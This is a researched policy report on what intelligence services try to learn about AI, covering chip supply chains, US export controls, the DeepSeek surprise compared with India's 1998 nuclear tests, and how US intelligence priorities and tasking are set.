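# What intelligence services try to learn about artificial intelligence: chip supply chains, export-control evasion, model security and frontier performance

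## How AI is made and how intelligence is gathered

Intelligence services collect information for governments, mostly information that other governments and foreign companies want to keep secret. Their subjects now include artificial intelligence. Armed forces want to use the most capable AI systems, which run on chips that very few factories can make, and since 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy those chips. Officials therefore keep asking who can make advanced AI chips and how many, how restricted chips reach buyers who are legally barred from having them, who is trying to steal AI models from the companies that built them, and how capable foreign developers' models are.

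Answering any of these questions requires some knowledge of how an AI model is made and how a government turns a question into an intelligence report.

### The production chain

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights until the program performs well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so making AI starts with the chips that do it, called AI accelerators.

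American companies dominate the design of AI chips. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research institute Epoch AI, names Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon as the four largest designers. The design software comes mainly from Cadence and Synopsys, also American, and MacroPolo lists it among the industry's chokepoints. Governments care about design because it determines a chip's performance, the measure used in export rules.

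How far China trails is harder to establish. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. Chhabra has a stake in the issue as head of national security at Anthropic, an AI company that competes with Chinese labs and argues for tight controls. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce. That percentage can't be compared directly with Chhabra's hundredfold figure, which counts chips rather than computing capacity. If Chhabra's two figures are right, multiplying them gives a capacity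 gap of about four hundredfold.

Factories print chip designs onto silicon by lithography, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and export restrictions keep it from selling them to China. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. This link in the supply chain is unusually easy for an intelligence service to monitor, because the only seller is in an allied country and the machines are few enough to count. Chinese factories instead make AI chips on older tools, using a process that Bresnick calls highly inefficient, though how inefficient it is remains an open question.

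Foundries manufacture chips that other companies design. TSMC of Taiwan leads by a wide margin. MacroPolo's overview, which is undated and may be out of date, lists only TSMC and Samsung as large-scale producers at 5 nanometres and below, and puts China's SMIC at 7. The industry names its chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Governments worry about foundries because a blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply, and because SMIC's progress determines how long export controls remain effective. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in early 2025, argues that the controls work only if Huawei and SMIC fail to offer a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC and large-scale smuggling stops.

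A processor is of little use for large models without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes all three as effectively sold out. According to its figures for 2025, the four big chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value and a similar share of the main advanced packaging technology, but only about 12 percent of the advanced processor dies. A forecast of AI chip output based on processor wafers alone would therefore have tracked the wrong constraint. China may be different, since its foundries are short of good wafers too.

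Manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, then build the accelerators into servers. Intelligence services are mostly interested in where the servers go, because a distributor can resell them and a freight company can send them somewhere other than the address on the export licence.

Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that most of the largest AI systems were in the United States. On the same programme, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, part of it for Chinese companies. You therefore can't tell from a data centre's location who uses its chips. Electricity is the only input in which China is clearly ahead. By Chhabra's account, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure.

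The training run comes next, and the accelerators process text and other data for weeks or months. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose January 2025 release briefly cut Nvidia's market value by more than $600 billion, reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, and 2,000 chips running continuously would need 58 days. Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by CSIS, objects that the final run is a poor guide to a project's actual cost. American labs still led at the frontier when Chhabra testified. Governments watch this stage because the amount of computing used in a run gives some advance indication of how capable the model will be.

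Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies it can run the model without having paid for the chips or failed experiments used to develop it, so it is the obvious thing to steal. American labs hold many of the most valuable weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on certain weights, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the government formally removed the control in November 2026.

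Finally, the developer releases the model, either by publishing the weights or by keeping them and selling access. Foreign governments can then test it. Access also allows distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chhabra accuses Chinese labs of using distillation to stay close behind American ones.

### What the United States restricts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls. Its first broad rule on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment dates from 7 October 2022, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS tightened the chip limits in October 2023 and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the HBM addition in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

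By late 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to some forty countries or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had confirmed the rule on Chinese companies in guidance of 31 May, which the law firm Crowell & Moring covers in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for China itself, but since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", which multiplies arithmetic speed by the length in bits of the numbers involved, and its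 memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. A rule of November 2026 added five countries and overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### From a question to an answer

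Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle. It begins with a customer, such as a Commerce official who must set next year's licence policy and needs to know how many accelerators Chinese foundries can produce. Once the services accept the question, it becomes a requirement. In the United States, requirements are prioritised under a classified ranking, which is governed by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework* directive. Tasking then divides the requirement among collectors, such as satellite operators and officers who run agents.

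Collection produces raw material, much of it useless until somebody decrypts, sorts and translates it. A translator who is new to chipmaking may turn *liánglǜ*, the Chinese term for yield (the share of working chips on a wafer), into "good rate", and readers may then not recognize the figure they needed. Analysts compare the fragments, write an answer and say how confident they are in it. The answer has to reach the official before the decision, at a level of secrecy that the official can work with. The official then explains what is still unclear, which sharpens the next version of the question. In practice, people constantly skip steps and go back to earlier ones.

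When the US drafted its first chip controls, nobody asked in time how quickly Nvidia could adapt an existing chip to comply. The 2022 limits covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of the connections between chips. Government sources told CSIS that the drafters expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed below one of the thresholds. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses so that it can switch off a defective part and still sell the rest. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow the connections without reducing processing power, and sold the result legally in China as the A800. The H800 followed after some light re-engineering.

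An engineer in California could probably have supplied the missing fact over the phone. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government did not change the limits until October 2023. Better intelligence collection would not have shortened that ten-month delay.

### What each kind of source can show

Intelligence services divide collection into disciplines by type of source. The question of which chips DeepSeek had, and how many, arose in early 2025 and shows how differently these disciplines work. The answer mattered because Nvidia's H100 had never been legal to sell in China, while the weaker H800 had once been legal to sell there for about a year.

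Open sources are materials anyone can read or buy, such as DeepSeek's papers, which named only one type of chip, the H800. The analyst Ben Thompson observed that many of the lab's engineering tricks make most sense on chips with slow connections between them, which is the H800's particular weakness. CSIS treats this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, and that seems right. But it isn't evidence that DeepSeek used only H800s, and a company with banned chips would have had good reason not to mention them.

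Human sources can report information that nobody has published. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous people in the industry, estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including at least 10,000 H100s. That contradicts the impression DeepSeek's papers give, and an outsider cannot tell whether the informants had counted machines or repeated gossip. Reports from secret agents are also hard to judge. An engineer inside a foundry may know its yield precisely but nothing about the work in the next building, and an agent who is paid for information has a motive to exaggerate or invent it.

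Financial records are usually too aggregated to show which chips went where. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to October 2023, but that total includes chips that few people use for AI, and the company breaks down revenue by billing location, which may differ from where the chips end up. Similarly, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to Chinese customers for the quarter to 25 October 2026, without saying how much of that was H200s. The Financial Express, relaying Reuters in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments and has not publicly said why. Bank transfers, which a service may be able to obtain, are more detailed and can identify a middleman, but they rarely establish what was shipped.

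DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, had built two data centres by mid-2022. An analyst can use satellite imagery of such a site to measure the cooling equipment and power supply, and so estimate the maximum number of chips that could run there. The roof hides the chips themselves, so the analyst cannot tell whether they are H100s or H800s.

Intercepted communications could in principle show which chips DeepSeek obtained and how many, since whoever bought them had to specify a model and a quantity. An intelligence service would need to access the right channel and get past its encryption, and careful people avoid putting such details in writing. It is not publicly known whether any service has such messages about DeepSeek.

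Open sources are sometimes more useful than secret ones. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Bresnick works, reviewed thousands of procurement documents published by the Chinese military and found requests for AI systems and for US-designed chips to run them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had repeatedly argued that the Chinese military was not interested in his company's products. The documents are fairly direct evidence against that claim. They are weaker evidence that the military obtained the chips, because they record requests rather than deliveries, and Bresnick sees no indication that US companies are the suppliers.

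### Learning what others have, and what they try to take

All of this is positive intelligence, the effort to learn what others have and intend. Counterintelligence is the effort to learn what others are trying to take, and to stop them. To learn how good a Chinese model is, a service looks to China, but to learn who is trying to steal an American model's weights, it has to start with the staff and network logs of the private American company that owns the model. In the United States, the FBI leads counterintelligence at home, while the CIA and the National Security Agency work mainly on foreign targets.

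Chip production and foreign model performance are subjects for positive intelligence, and model theft is one for counterintelligence. Chip smuggling does not fit neatly into either category. Like model theft, it involves taking American technology, but much of the evidence is in freight and payment records abroad, and the intelligence may well be for a prosecutor.

AI development and intelligence gathering also overlap when a foreign lab improves faster than expected, because the lab may have invented something or copied it. After DeepSeek's release, CSIS rejected claims by some commentators that the lab's results were propaganda, noting that researchers at US universities had already reproduced some of them. It also warned policymakers against attributing the lab's success to intellectual property theft.

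## Why general-purpose collection rarely notices AI developments

Intelligence services collect a great deal that no customer has asked about. A satellite photographs the same coast on every pass, and an operation against an arms dealer also brings in his accountant's emails. General-purpose collection, as the term is used here, serves such broad or standing purposes and is not prompted by a question about AI. Governments have already paid for it, and it surely turns up some useful items about AI chips and models. But an item has to pass several stages between an event and an official's desk, and at most of them people decide what to keep based on what customers have asked for.

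### How an item gets lost

The service first needs a source close enough to the work. For older strategic technologies, that mostly meant watching governments, because governments paid for them, but AI developed in companies. In CSIS's *International AI Policy*, the transcript of an event on 9 December 2024, Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, said the Defense Department had funded nuclear weapons, radar and the early internet. He said this gave the US government a better understanding of those technologies than many officials now have of frontier AI.

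Important AI work abroad may happen in places that intelligence services have no standing reason to watch. DeepSeek, for example, belonged to a hedge fund, where a service with excellent sources in China's defence ministry could easily have had none. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith describes a similar recognition problem with American startups that Chinese spies might target. A startup can go from obscure to strategically important within months, and Washington has no systematic way of noticing. The problem is presumably worse with foreign startups, which have no obligation to respond to inquiries from Washington.

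Collecting intelligence on companies is also legally awkward. The US government bars itself from corporate espionage that could benefit particular companies, but it wants scientific and technical intelligence on its adversaries. Chung (2025) writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that the line between the two is unclear enough to make agencies cautious and slow to commit resources. Chung is a former US intelligence officer, so the claim is informed, but Chung gives no examples to support it.

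Even a service that has access can't read everything, so it selects by phone number, email address, name or search term. *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington non-profit, cites some 6.7 billion smartphone users and 8,500 active satellites, and concludes that there is now more data than any intelligence community can keep up with. A search list for missile proliferation contains the names of missile parts and known front companies. If a trading firm emails a quotation for a rack of servers, nothing in the message matches the list, so no one at the service sees it.

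Material that does get through may be in Chinese, and translators work through their queue by priority. The reader then has to recognize why the text matters. The names of the once-legal H800 chip and the banned H100 differ by a single digit. OpenAI's o1 was the company's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In late 2024, a report that a Chinese model had matched o1 would have startled a machine-learning researcher, but a linguist who had spent ten years on military logistics would have read it as an ordinary test score.

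The reader next decides whether the item deserves a report. AI evidence is often passed over at this stage because it looks like ordinary trade. Companies lawfully buy servers, lease buildings, sign power contracts and hire graduates every day. Unlike a crate of missile guidance parts, a crate of servers is suspicious only to somebody who knows which buyers are barred from having them. If the reader has no requirement to answer, the safe choice is to move on to the next item. Chung expects reporting on export controls to remain sporadic until somebody gives clear direction.

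A finished report may still not reach the people who need it. If it has no named customer, it goes to a general distribution list or a database, and the Commerce official who would have understood it may not have access to either. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in the national-security news site The Cipher Brief, recommends that more staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security hold clearances so that they can drive the requirements themselves.

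Much AI research is public, but intelligence services exist to obtain secrets and have tended to treat public material as somebody else's job. A review by Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee found little sign that US agencies' most sophisticated collection was producing information of value to policymakers (Fortune, 2023). It called for better use of open sources to predict pandemics and the fall of governments. The review wasn't about AI, but the case for open sources is, if anything, stronger there.

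### An invented example

Several modest losses in a row have a larger combined effect than most people expect. The chances in the example below are invented, because there are no public measurements of the real ones, and the agencies may not have any either. The example starts with 100 items that would help answer a question about AI, and merges the last two stages above into one.

| Stage | Chance without tasking | Items left | Chance with tasking | Items left |
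|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source covers the item | 0.2 | 20 | 0.6 | 60 |
| The system selects it | 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 42 |
| A reader translates and understands it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 33.6 |
| Somebody reports it to a customer who can use it | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 26.9 |

The losses multiply because each chance applies only to what the previous stages let through. A translator never sees an email that the search list dropped. No single chance is absurdly low without tasking, and tasking raises each one by a factor of roughly three to seven. Together, those increases raise the yield from 0.18 items to about 27, nearly 150 times as many.

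One item may be enough to alert the service. If the 100 items passed or failed independently, the untasked service would have about a one in six chance of receiving at least one of them. The real chance is lower because items tend to fail together. A service with no source at a company misses everything from that company.

Selection is the best stage to fix first. Raising the chance of selection alone to its tasked level would increase the yield sevenfold, from 0.18 to 1.26, while better coverage would only triple it. Selection is also quick to fix, since adding company names and chip models to a search list might take an analyst an afternoon, whereas a new source inside a foreign company can take years. Naming a customer is about as quick but increases the yield less. If the service added no new sources but fixed every stage except coverage, about nine items in 100 would arrive, fifty times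 the original yield.

The example leaves out the irrelevant items that a wider filter would also let through, which take up the same translators' time. Someone also has to know the right names before anyone can add them to a search list.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. The company claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that its models had cost far less to develop than American ones. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that Nvidia's shares fell 18 percent on 27 January.

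The next day, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications and that President Trump saw a "wake-up call" for the American industry, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). The journalist David Meyer wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025) that the administration appeared as unprepared as investors. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, gave a calmer assessment in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He considered R1 roughly comparable to o1, released about four months earlier, and put the American lead at three to six months.

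Public signs had existed since DeepSeek's founding in 2023. The Cipher Brief cites Chinese press profiles from that year that described the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence and its "massive" 1,950-square-metre office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. It adds that Hangzhou, the company's home city, was reimbursing AI developers for computing costs at up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year, the largest such scheme in China.

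These are weaker clues than the article suggests. An office of that size holds perhaps two hundred desks, and an analyst looking through a subsidy scheme in a city full of technology companies would have found a long list of names. DeepSeek's research papers were better evidence. In a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), the political scientist Amy Zegart said that a research assistant had used AI tools to search the web and found career details for 201 of the 223 people named on the company's five papers. More than half had never trained outside China. This would have been useful to anyone who assumed that Chinese labs depended on American universities. Finding it required no secret sources, but Zegart's team did the work only after the surprise.

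Some people had been paying attention to DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis had published several pieces on its capabilities. A couple of weeks into the uproar, Zegart met with Stanford's AI faculty and learned that none of them was surprised, because they had been following the company for a couple of years. Her interviewer, the China scholar Elizabeth Economy, had heard the same from people in American AI companies. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in the institute's reaction to the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan that people were discussing DeepSeek's significance in open sources months before it became widely known in the United States.

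The Cipher Brief cites reports that some Pentagon employees had tried the chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and a letter from Senator Ted Budd (2025) cites a Bloomberg story about staff who used it for days before the Pentagon blocked it. Neither account suggests that anyone wrote a warning.

Little of this seems to have reached Washington. In the newsletter From the New World, the writer recalls never hearing DeepSeek mentioned there in 2024, and estimates that common knowledge in universities and industry takes about two years to arrive. That is one person's memory, but it fits what officials said.

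The officials did have some relevant information. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told people at the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek arrived five months later, so OpenAI was about right on the timing, but it had expected the first lab to catch up to be American. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI described these conversations at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025).

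Zegart said flatly that DeepSeek surprised the CIA, but she didn't say how she knew. The Cipher Brief is more careful. It acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard to judge what the agencies knew, then infers from the surprise of senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations that nobody had given a proper warning. That inference is reasonable but uncertain. The agencies may have collected nothing useful, or an analyst may have had a good paper stuck in review. A warning may also have gone to outgoing officials in December, since the new administration was only eight days old when Leavitt spoke. Outsiders could not have told these cases apart, and officials who had ignored a warning would have had little reason to mention it.

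### India's nuclear tests in 1998

An older surprise is better documented because the director of central intelligence commissioned a review and let its author discuss it in public. On 11 May 1998 India began a series of nuclear tests that US intelligence had failed to predict. Three weeks later the director, Tenet, admitted in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence* (1998), "We did not get it right."

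India's 1998 nuclear tests also had public warning signs. The Hindu nationalist BJP had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and it took office in March. Best's 1998 report for Congress, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, adds that American agencies had caught India preparing a test at the same site, Pokharan, in late 1995. Many observers believed the diplomatic protest that followed had stopped that test. In spring 1998, however, Indian leaders assured American officials that they would do nothing hasty, and US intelligence watched the site regularly but not constantly.

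George Tenet gave retired Admiral David Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report remains secret, but he summarised it at a press conference. The agencies collected more imagery than they had people to examine, so much of it ended up "on the cutting room floor", and only one analyst was regularly assigned to this problem. When Jeremiah's own team had ten analysts review the old material for about five days, they found signs that something might be happening. He cautioned that similar activity had come and gone at the site for years.

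Jeremiah's recommendation on priorities is the most relevant to tasking. Collection favoured the so-called rogue states across the board, and he wanted the most important issues in other countries to compete with them on more equal terms. Nuclear proliferation, as Best notes, was already among the government's highest concerns, but India was not. DeepSeek probably presented the opposite problem, since few countries can have ranked above China, but a chatbot company was not an obvious target there.

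Jeremiah blamed American failings and Indian secrecy about equally. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence who obtained some of the records, reached a similar conclusion in DNA India. Steven Young of the British-American Security Information Council was harsher at the time, telling The Independent that satellites had shown increasing activity but "they weren't looking at it". Jeremiah's retrospective exercise partly supports Young, but it also shows that the signs were much easier to read once everyone knew what had happened.

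The precedent applies only in part, because India was hiding a government operation from satellites, while DeepSeek was publishing papers and trying to attract users. If the agencies did miss DeepSeek, concealment would not explain why.

### Was collection really the problem?

In both cases, one could object that the agencies had enough information but failed to think about it, or that officials failed to listen. Best gives this objection a good deal of weight. Analysts tend to discount actions that seem irrational to them, and few in Washington could see why India would accept the economic penalties for testing. An article in Institutional Investor offers a similar explanation for DeepSeek. AI companies and stock analysts read scientific papers as part of their jobs, and many of them already knew about DeepSeek, but R1 still surprised them because they had assumed the American lead was insurmountable.

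On the public evidence, this objection is largely right about DeepSeek. Anyone could download the papers for free, so in the terms of the invented example, the first chance was close to 1 and any losses came at later steps. Spending more on satellites or agents would have been a poor remedy.

Tasking could still have helped, because a requirement sets work for analysts as well as collectors. If a customer had asked in mid-2024 which Chinese lab was closest to the American frontier, and how many months behind it was, analysts would have had to list the labs, read their papers and name one. They might still have underrated DeepSeek, as many well-informed people did, but they would have had to consider it. The officials who heard OpenAI's estimate of its lead could also have asked whether any Chinese company might close it.

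Open-source analysts were plainly good enough at tracking DeepSeek's existence, staff and published methods, but they depended on the company's openness. DeepSeek released its weights and described its methods but did not disclose its training data, and outsiders still disagree about how many chips it had. A lab that stopped publishing would quickly become harder to follow, which is a problem for the more radical view that governments should leave AI to open-source analysts. Accounts of who saw DeepSeek coming also involve some hindsight. People who had followed the company for two years had not necessarily predicted that it would match o1 in January, and the evidence that the Stanford professors were not surprised comes from a conversation held after the event.

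Open sources therefore seem the right place to start, with secret collection reserved for what the companies leave out. Deciding what has been left out requires a specific question and people who can talk to the experts, which is difficult to arrange. The Cipher Brief says US intelligence officers must meet onerous requirements before approaching American companies, because the agencies treat the contact as foreign intelligence collection.

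The newest argument against tasking is that machines can now read everything. Usher and colleagues proposed in 2024 that agencies adapt large AI models to their own data to automate discovery and analysis. Models have improved a great deal since then. A current one can translate a Chinese purchase order, recognise the chip it lists and explain why the buyer shouldn't have it, so it can catch much of what human readers used to miss.

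If machine triage in the invented example raised selection and understanding to their tasked levels and changed nothing else, about 3.4 items in 100 would arrive. That is almost nineteen times the untasked yield, possibly at a modest cost, and any service that can do this should. But it is only an eighth of the tasked yield, because software can't read messages the service never collected and doesn't find a customer for a report.

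False alarms are another problem. Suppose a service holds a million items, of which 100 matter. A very good model finds 70 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the rest. Analysts then receive about 1,070 items, of which roughly one in fifteen is useful. They could ask the model to rank the items, but it would need a standard of importance, which a requirement supplies. A model could also look for anything new or unusual without being given a topic. This is probably the best argument for bulk search, since it might catch a company nobody had thought to ask about. But a growing industry produces something new every day, and somebody still has to decide which developments deserve an official's time.

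In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan asked how quickly intelligence agencies could get a newly released model into their classified systems and redesign their work around it. He thought structural obstacles probably stood in the way, though he said he had never worked in an intelligence agency and wasn't highly confident. If he is right, the best triage software may not be available on the systems that hold the secret data.

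### What tasking costs

Every hour that a satellite or a translator spends on AI is taken from another subject. Jeremiah thought the agencies should have increased their coverage of India after the BJP came to power, perhaps at the expense of other areas, and he called the earlier choice a matter of allocating scarce resources. It is easier to say in hindsight that India deserved more coverage than to decide in advance which country should get less.

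Tasking also narrows what people look for. By 1998 American analysts knew which signs had preceded India's earlier test preparations, and the Indians had learned from the 1995 protest some of what the satellites could see. According to Clark (2021), Indian crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking spot by dawn. They covered the shafts with camouflage netting and used code words on the radio, and visiting scientists travelled in small groups under false identities. None of the expected signs appeared. In Jeremiah's account, the agencies had been busy enough on the nuclear issue, but they were looking for the preparations they expected rather than the ones India made. Collecting more against the same list of signs would have made analysts more confident that no test was coming.

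A requirement can also reflect the customer's assumptions. An official in 2024 who believed that Chinese labs could advance only by smuggling chips might have asked the agencies how the smuggling worked. Collectors would have looked for smuggled chips and found some, which would have seemed to confirm the official's belief. Everyone would have been honest, but the question did not cover a lab that got more out of the weaker chips it had bought legally, as DeepSeek said it had.

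Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and having some analysts argue for a different reading of the same evidence. Best doubted that this would ever fully overcome an agency's consensus. It may help to word requirements so that they leave room for an unwelcome answer, for instance by asking what would explain a lab's progress instead of how the lab broke the rules. It would also help to keep some people free of requirements altogether, though managers will reassign them first when budgets tighten.

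The AI Action Plan recommends that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications", which Guest welcomes as a way to avoid another surprise like DeepSeek. What agencies monitor would still depend on which projects someone decides to count as "frontier". DeepSeek probably would not have qualified in 2023, when the Chinese press was writing favorably about its new office.

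## From a presidential priority to a collection task

Satellite operators, translators and agent handlers have more work than they can do, so they decide what to do first by consulting a ranking of priorities that originates with the President. If an analyst wants more reporting on Chinese AI labs, their question has to be included in that ranking, and then someone has to rewrite it as a task that a collector can carry out.

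### How a topic gets its rank

President Biden set out the procedure for setting intelligence priorities in July 2022, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-12*. It is unclear whether the Trump administration has since replaced it. The top list, the President's Intelligence Priorities, covers the most important topics. The deputies of the cabinet members on the National Security Council must meet at least every two years to update it. If the deputies can't agree, the question goes to the cabinet members, and if they disagree too, the President decides.

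Two years is a long time in AI. A company like DeepSeek could appear and surprise everyone between two scheduled reviews.

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the American intelligence agencies, then produces the longer, more detailed National Intelligence Priorities Framework (NIPF). Its rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 204, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence last revised in January 2021. Cabinet secretaries who need intelligence, agency heads, and the managers responsible for particular regions or kinds of collection all submit requests. For each topic, a senior official called an Intelligence Topic Expert settles the competing requests and recommends priorities to the DNI, who approves them.

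Each topic in the NIPF ranking has a common code that agencies must use on their collection requirements and analysis programmes. The managers for each kind of collection translate the ranking into requirements for their own systems, and an interagency board advises on the best use of collectors. When two requirements compete for the same satellite, the DNI can settle the conflict, unless the President has directed otherwise or the Secretary of Defense holds the tasking authority under an agreed plan. Agencies store their finished reports in a shared library, which the DNI's staff use to check whether the agencies are responding to the priorities. The DNI reports the result to the President once a year.

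Only the DNI may change a priority. The DNI can do so at the direction of the President or the National Security Advisor, on the recommendation of a routine review, or without waiting for a review when a new issue emerges. A Commerce official worried about chip smuggling can therefore only ask, through the Commerce Secretary, for the issue to be ranked higher.

NSM-12 also has an emergency provision that lets the DNI, after consulting the National Security Advisor, raise any item in the NIPF to Priority 1 for up to 180 days at a time. The memorandum refers to "period(s)", so the DNI can apparently renew the increase, and it sets no limit on renewals. Whether anyone used the provision for DeepSeek is secret, but if the DNI had raised the company to Priority 1 on 28 January 2025, amid the uproar over R1, the first period would have ended on 27 July. That is enough time to read all of the company's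 papers and photograph its data centres repeatedly, but probably not to recruit an engineer inside it. An agency also has little reason to start such a long operation for a topic that may soon fall back to its old rank.

The 2021 revision of Directive 204 removed some safeguards. Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 version, officials had to publish the NIPF annually, review it quarterly and weigh how exposure of signals intelligence operations would affect American commercial and economic interests. The newer version sets no fixed timetable and has officials consider only the risk of exposing the priorities themselves. In *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities*, the Federation of American Scientists called the reason for the change unclear and quoted a spokeswoman for the DNI's office, who said that PPD-28, the underlying presidential limits on signals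 intelligence, still applied.

Exposing the priorities could do real damage in this field, because a foreign lab that learned which of its suppliers American collectors were watching could change suppliers or buy through somebody else. The DNI's office prepares a version of the ranking for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The standard distribution list does not include the allies best placed to answer questions about chip production: the Netherlands, which makes EUV machines, and South Korea, which makes most of the world's HBM.

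### Three instructions about AI

Three White House documents have told the intelligence agencies to do more about AI, and they differ in what they asked for.

Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. Section 3.2 dealt with protecting American AI from foreign spies. Staff at the National Security Council and the DNI's office had 90 days to review both priority lists and recommend changes that would help the agencies identify threats to American AI companies and related industries such as chipmaking. The DNI's office also had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreigners could disrupt or compromise them.

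The first deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the second fell in April. His administration had not written the order. The staff may have finished the first task early, but nobody has said so publicly. Even a review of the priorities completed on time might not have helped with DeepSeek, which became front-page news within days of the first deadline. The staff were supposed to look for foreigners who threatened American labs, and that task did not cover a Chinese lab's technical progress.

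The Trump administration's first instruction came in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which recommended that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The recommendation appears under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", just after a proposal to compare how widely American and foreign security agencies use AI, so an official looking for intelligence policy might easily have missed it. *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, by the law firm McDermott, described the plan as a set of nonbinding goals.

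On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a binding directive that rescinded NSM-25. Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The instruction on foreign AI is a single paragraph, section 4(e).

| | NSM-25, section 3.2(b) | AI Action Plan | NSPM-11, section 4(e) |
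|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 October 2024 | 23 July 2025 | 5 June 2026 |
| Who acts | National Security Council staff and the DNI's office, joined by other departments for the supply-chain list | Intelligence agencies, Energy Department, CAISI (the Commerce centre that tests AI models), National Security Council, White House science office | The DNI, with the intelligence agencies |
| Action | Review priorities; list weak points in the supply chain and reduce the risks | Prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence | Prioritise collection and analysis |
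| Subject | Foreign intelligence threats to American AI and chipmaking | Foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security | Foreign AI technologies, uses and policies |
| Deadline | 90 days for the review, 180 for the list | None | None |
| Force | Presidential directive, now rescinded | Nonbinding recommendation | Presidential directive |

Between 2024 and 2026, the public instruction on intelligence priorities moved from counterintelligence to positive intelligence. The DNI's duty to set priorities now covers the study of foreign AI, though another clause of NSPM-11 still provides for protection through security partnerships with willing AI companies.

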